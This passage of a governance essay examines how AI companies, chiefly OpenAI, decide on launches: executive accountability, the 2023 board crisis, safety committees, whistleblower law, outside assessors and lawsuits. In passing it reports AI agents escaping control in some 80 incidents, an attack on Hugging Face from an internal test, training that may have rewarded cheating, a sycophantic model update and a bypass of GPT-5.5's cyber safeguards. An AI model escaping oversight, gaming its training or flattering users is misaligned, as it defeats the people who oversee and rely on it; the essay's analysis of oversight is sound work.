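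The reasons would be more useful if they were specific enough to prove wrong. A company can later check a claim like "the monitor will catch at least 95% of these attacks", but not one like "the benefits outweigh the risks". It could then find out over several years whether its executives or its reviewers had better judgement. Barrett and colleagues would have decision-makers also write down what they don't understand about a system and whether it matters. Having to write that he didn't know how the monitor worked might prompt a chief executive to ask somebody before the launch.

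Lawyers may dislike such records, because a plaintiff could obtain them after an accident. Executives might therefore write as little as possible or discourage reviewers from making formal recommendations. To guard against this, the company should record each recommendation before leadership responds, and include the cases where leadership agreed.

### The case for one accountable chief executive

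There are good reasons to let one person decide. Somebody has to compare the danger with the benefit, and a reviewer who answers only for accidents has little reason to care about the 18 safe systems she holds back. When several people can block a launch, each can assume another will find the fault. If the chief executive alone decides, everybody knows whom to hold responsible. He can also act quickly, and OpenAI's rule that the SAG can't block a decision by delaying is sensibly meant to allow that.

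The chief executive might also have good judgement. If he assessed 90% of flagged cases correctly, he would do slightly better than a veto even when L is 19. But outsiders can't estimate this figure for any chief executive, and the company probably doesn't know it either.

The need for speed is a much stronger argument for a power to stop than for a power to proceed. An emergency may require somebody to shut down a model within minutes, but very few require a company to release one. A chief executive can keep the right to stop any launch, even one that every reviewer supports, without anyone else's agreement, and still need the head of safety's agreement to release a system that could do irreversible harm.

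Accountability is also weaker if nobody can find out what the person at the top knew when he decided. It may fail entirely if people inside a company use its AI systems to accumulate power without anybody noticing, which is one of the scenarios that worry Stix and her co-authors, because the person at the top could be one of them.

A chief executive who thinks the head of safety uses her veto badly should be able to replace her, since otherwise one overcautious person could hold up releases for years. But the veto would mean little if he could dismiss her and launch the next day. To prevent this, the company could keep her objection in force until her successor has reviewed the same evidence and given written reasons for withdrawing it.

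## Can boards, employees and outside assessors correct what the chief executive hears?

A chief executive who replaces his head of safety still answers to a board that can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because they no longer believed what he told them, but five days later he was set to return. Employees and outside assessors can also challenge what a chief executive believes. But hardly anyone has everything needed to do this effectively: knowledge of what is happening inside the company, freedom to tell somebody who can act, and some way to stop a launch or a test.

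### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board whose duty was to the company's mission, not to investors. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified at the Musk trial that she had thought this structure was built to resist pressure from investors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the board could do this only if the company's leaders kept it informed, and she said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what the chief executive told them.

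Her fellow director Helen Toner had described the problem at more length in a 2024 interview. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, so the directors took a long time to act. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman said he didn't benefit from it.

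The directors' most important information came from two executives who worked with Sam Altman every day. Bloomberg Government reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He took them to the board in a 52-page memo. Much of the material, including screenshots and records of text messages, reportedly came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). On 16 November four directors, including Sutskever, signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

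The board said little publicly beyond stating that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees therefore had to judge the decision without seeing the memo, and most of them sided with him. Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would leave unless they explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Microsoft's chief executive offered to hire everyone at OpenAI, and more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign at once. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

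Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who had done most to inform the board, both signed the employees' letter, and Murati signed it first. Toner complained that Murati never told her own team how much she had contributed to the dismissal. Murati said in her deposition that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board hadn't followed a process people could trust, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Sutskever likewise said he had changed sides to save the company from destruction, which doesn't mean he had decided his memo was wrong. He confirmed in court that he had accused Altman in the memo of a "consistent pattern of lying", Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

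Altman told the court that he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest. He also recalled telling the directors at the time that their way of carrying out the decision was terrible, according to Lopatto (2026). Some of his critics seem to agree with him on this second point.

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the affair. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner had said much the same in December 2023. Shivon Zilis, a director until earlier in 2023, testified that her main concern was that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened. Musk's lawyers represented her, so she was hardly neutral, but OpenAI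 did publish only a summary of the review.

Trust and safety are harder to separate than the review suggests. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified for Musk, who paid him $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The trial didn't establish that Altman did this. But Schizer is right that a board can't oversee safety if it can't believe the chief executive's account of which models his staff have reviewed.

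No OpenAI director seems to have been trying to stop a particular release in 2023, so the crisis isn't good evidence of whether a board can. It does show that dismissal is hard to use as a remedy. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without the people who wanted him back. A board in that position may put up with many smaller faults, because none of them is worth the risk of losing the company. If the directors had ordered a one-month delay to one product, the staff and Microsoft would have had much less reason to rebel.

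### A committee that can delay a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), created in May 2024, has that more limited power. Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. OpenAI later declined to comment on why Altman left. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published early in 2025, says the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

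In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after securing 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain has checked one by one. Several concern the committee:

- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board, and it has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
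- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe meetings of the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director was also to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

It is uncertain how well these protections work. In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director, Kolter was still the only director who didn't serve on both boards. The two directors who had joined that summer served on both, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A director can be loyal to the nonprofit's mission and still want the company to do well, but when a launch is disputed, nearly everyone who is supposed to check the company is also responsible for running it.

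The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Those people report to the company's management. They may be willing to tell the committee bad news, but the committee has to know whom to ask. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, although the nonprofit has the right to halt a release.

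The two delays that the committee formally requested met no resistance, according to Kolter, whereas the dismissal of Altman had caused a revolt within days. But those delays concerned models that OpenAI had brought to the committee for a final review. The attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test, which didn't require such a review. It isn't known whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. OpenAI did give the committee oversight of the investigation after the attack.

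The contract that sets out the committee's approval right isn't public either, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as matters of safety and security. If only releases count, the committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model but not from training or testing it. The company also hasn't confirmed that the right would survive a stock-market listing, after which blocking a release could disappoint many more shareholders.

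Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and who choose some of its directors, with the right to choose a majority in time. The trustees cannot veto a launch and can influence one mainly through the directors they pick. But the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive to show them more than OpenAI's directors now receive. If he and the officer in charge of the policy decided to go ahead with a model, they had to share that decision with the board and the trust before acting on it, along with the report on the model's capabilities and any internal or external feedback.

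Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. There seems to be no public case of the trust stopping a release, so it is hard to say how it would do in a real dispute. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so in a crisis like OpenAI's, the investors could win without getting signatures from 750 employees.

### What employees can report, and to whom

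Employees usually know about a problem long before directors do. But until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had agreed not to disparage OpenAI only because he would otherwise have lost his shares, and that he wasn't allowed to mention that the agreement existed. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his shares so that he could speak.

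After Vox reported on these terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should never have existed. He also wrote that he hadn't known about it and should have. If he didn't know, this is a small example of the problem boards face, since the chief executive was unaware of a rule that discouraged people from telling the public what was wrong.

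California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

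Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must give the person who filed the report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee can now get a warning to the board without the directors asking for it or the chief executive deciding whether to forward it. But the warning can take up to three months to arrive. A report filed just after a quarterly update in April 2026 might not have reached the directors until July, around the time of the attack on Hugging Face.

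SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of the two people who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring worked on safety and the other built products, the act would have protected only the first, and only if the danger was serious enough. It would not have protected either of them for talking to The New York Times. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected illegal conduct to the authorities or a supervisor, but many risky decisions are legal.

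Someone who thinks a chatbot flatters its users too much would also struggle to qualify, because the danger has to be catastrophic. Federal law doesn't appear to fill these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have passed.

There is very little evidence about how often employees use the legal routes. The emails show that some are willing to warn executives directly, and the articles about those emails show that some go to reporters when that fails. California's attorney general must start publishing an anonymised yearly summary of employees' reports in 2027. Even then, a low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that employees saw few dangers, that managers dealt with the dangers informally, or that employees were afraid to report them.

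In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was that they shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. The company may have had a good reason, since any employer has secrets to protect and outsiders can't judge what the three shared. But colleagues who also don't know the details may well become more careful about what they tell an assessor. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside assessors.

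### The agreements of 16 November 2026

In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it will study | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
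| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring has no agreed scope yet |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they miss | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Can't publish results about models that only staff use |
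| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the study, OpenAI will let assessors see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Someone who can query only a finished model cannot find out whether its training rewarded cheating, which was one of the important questions after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo and METR will both be able to look for evidence of this.

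Outside assessors still see less than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to staff. In 2025, the Model Behavior team raised some of its objections to the sycophantic GPT-4o update in a Slack channel. An assessor with access only to test results would have seen good scores but not those objections.

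If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it also stops such an employee from quietly telling Apollo where to look. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

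Some people have begun to write such standards. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework published by AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AGI readiness, launched in January 2026. The framework defines four levels of assurance for AI audits. OpenAI could at least state which of these levels it thinks its agreements reach.

Apollo is also limited in what it can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not know what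 information was missing.

That is still an improvement on the pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran inside OpenAI from July to August 2026. Each group sent one researcher, whom OpenAI staff accompanied. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The two groups couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

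The companies worry that assessors could carry trade secrets to a rival. The worry is reasonable, but ordinary employees also know these secrets and often leave for competitors. OpenAI's devices never left its premises during the pilot, which prevents most copying. It is harder to control what assessors remember, and that risk perhaps justifies some limits on the most valuable details of how a model works. It seems a much weaker reason to keep assessors from hearing that staff had skipped a test.

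As thezvi notes, none of the four studies is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's planned second study comes closest, because it would cover how test results influence release decisions. If it goes ahead, it could let outsiders compare what the tests found with what the company then did, possibly for the first time. Goodfire's work is more like technical help for OpenAI, which could still make the models safer but counts for less as an independent opinion.

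Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. This slightly overstates OpenAI's control over METR, which may set its own priorities within the training run it studies. Giving assessors more of the AI agents' messages also wouldn't help much if they couldn't interpret them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, admitted afterwards that there weren't good ways to understand many AI agents working together.

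Assessors also need to see the version that the company releases. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI learned of the problem from the institute but decided by itself whether the fix was enough.

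Anthropic made its pledge first, and evaluators' work there may already be having an effect. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its models, apparently as an example of what outside evaluators have revealed. The report caused concern about how close the leading companies are to fully automating that development. This example suggests that the evaluators could publish something uncomfortable for the company, though it doesn't show whether they had the same access as an employee.

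### Audits and lawsuits

OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September 2026, and it calls for an external auditor, a board committee and internal controls. The auditor and the committee could be useful together, because an auditor who reports to a committee of directors doesn't depend on the chief executive to pass on the findings. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could choose a friendly auditor or give the committee little information.

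Illinois requires audits by law, so a developer can't drop them as easily as it could a promise. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, says some members of Congress want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. It also notes that AI companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An audit would probably shorten such delays, but it would not by itself stop a launch unless the law or the company's rules gave the auditor's findings that effect.

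A court can order a company to stop. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack asks for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models, and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant. The state may count violations differently, for instance by the number of people it says OpenAI misled, but the order would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

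The lawsuit also names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee safety. If a judge held the foundation responsible, directors would have a much stronger personal reason to ask what their staff know.

The attorney general could find out things the assessors couldn't. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in October, and according to the complaint, the company told the office about the 80 incidents. He could then publish the number, which neither the SSC nor any employee had done. But he sued four months after the attack, and no court has yet ruled on his claims.
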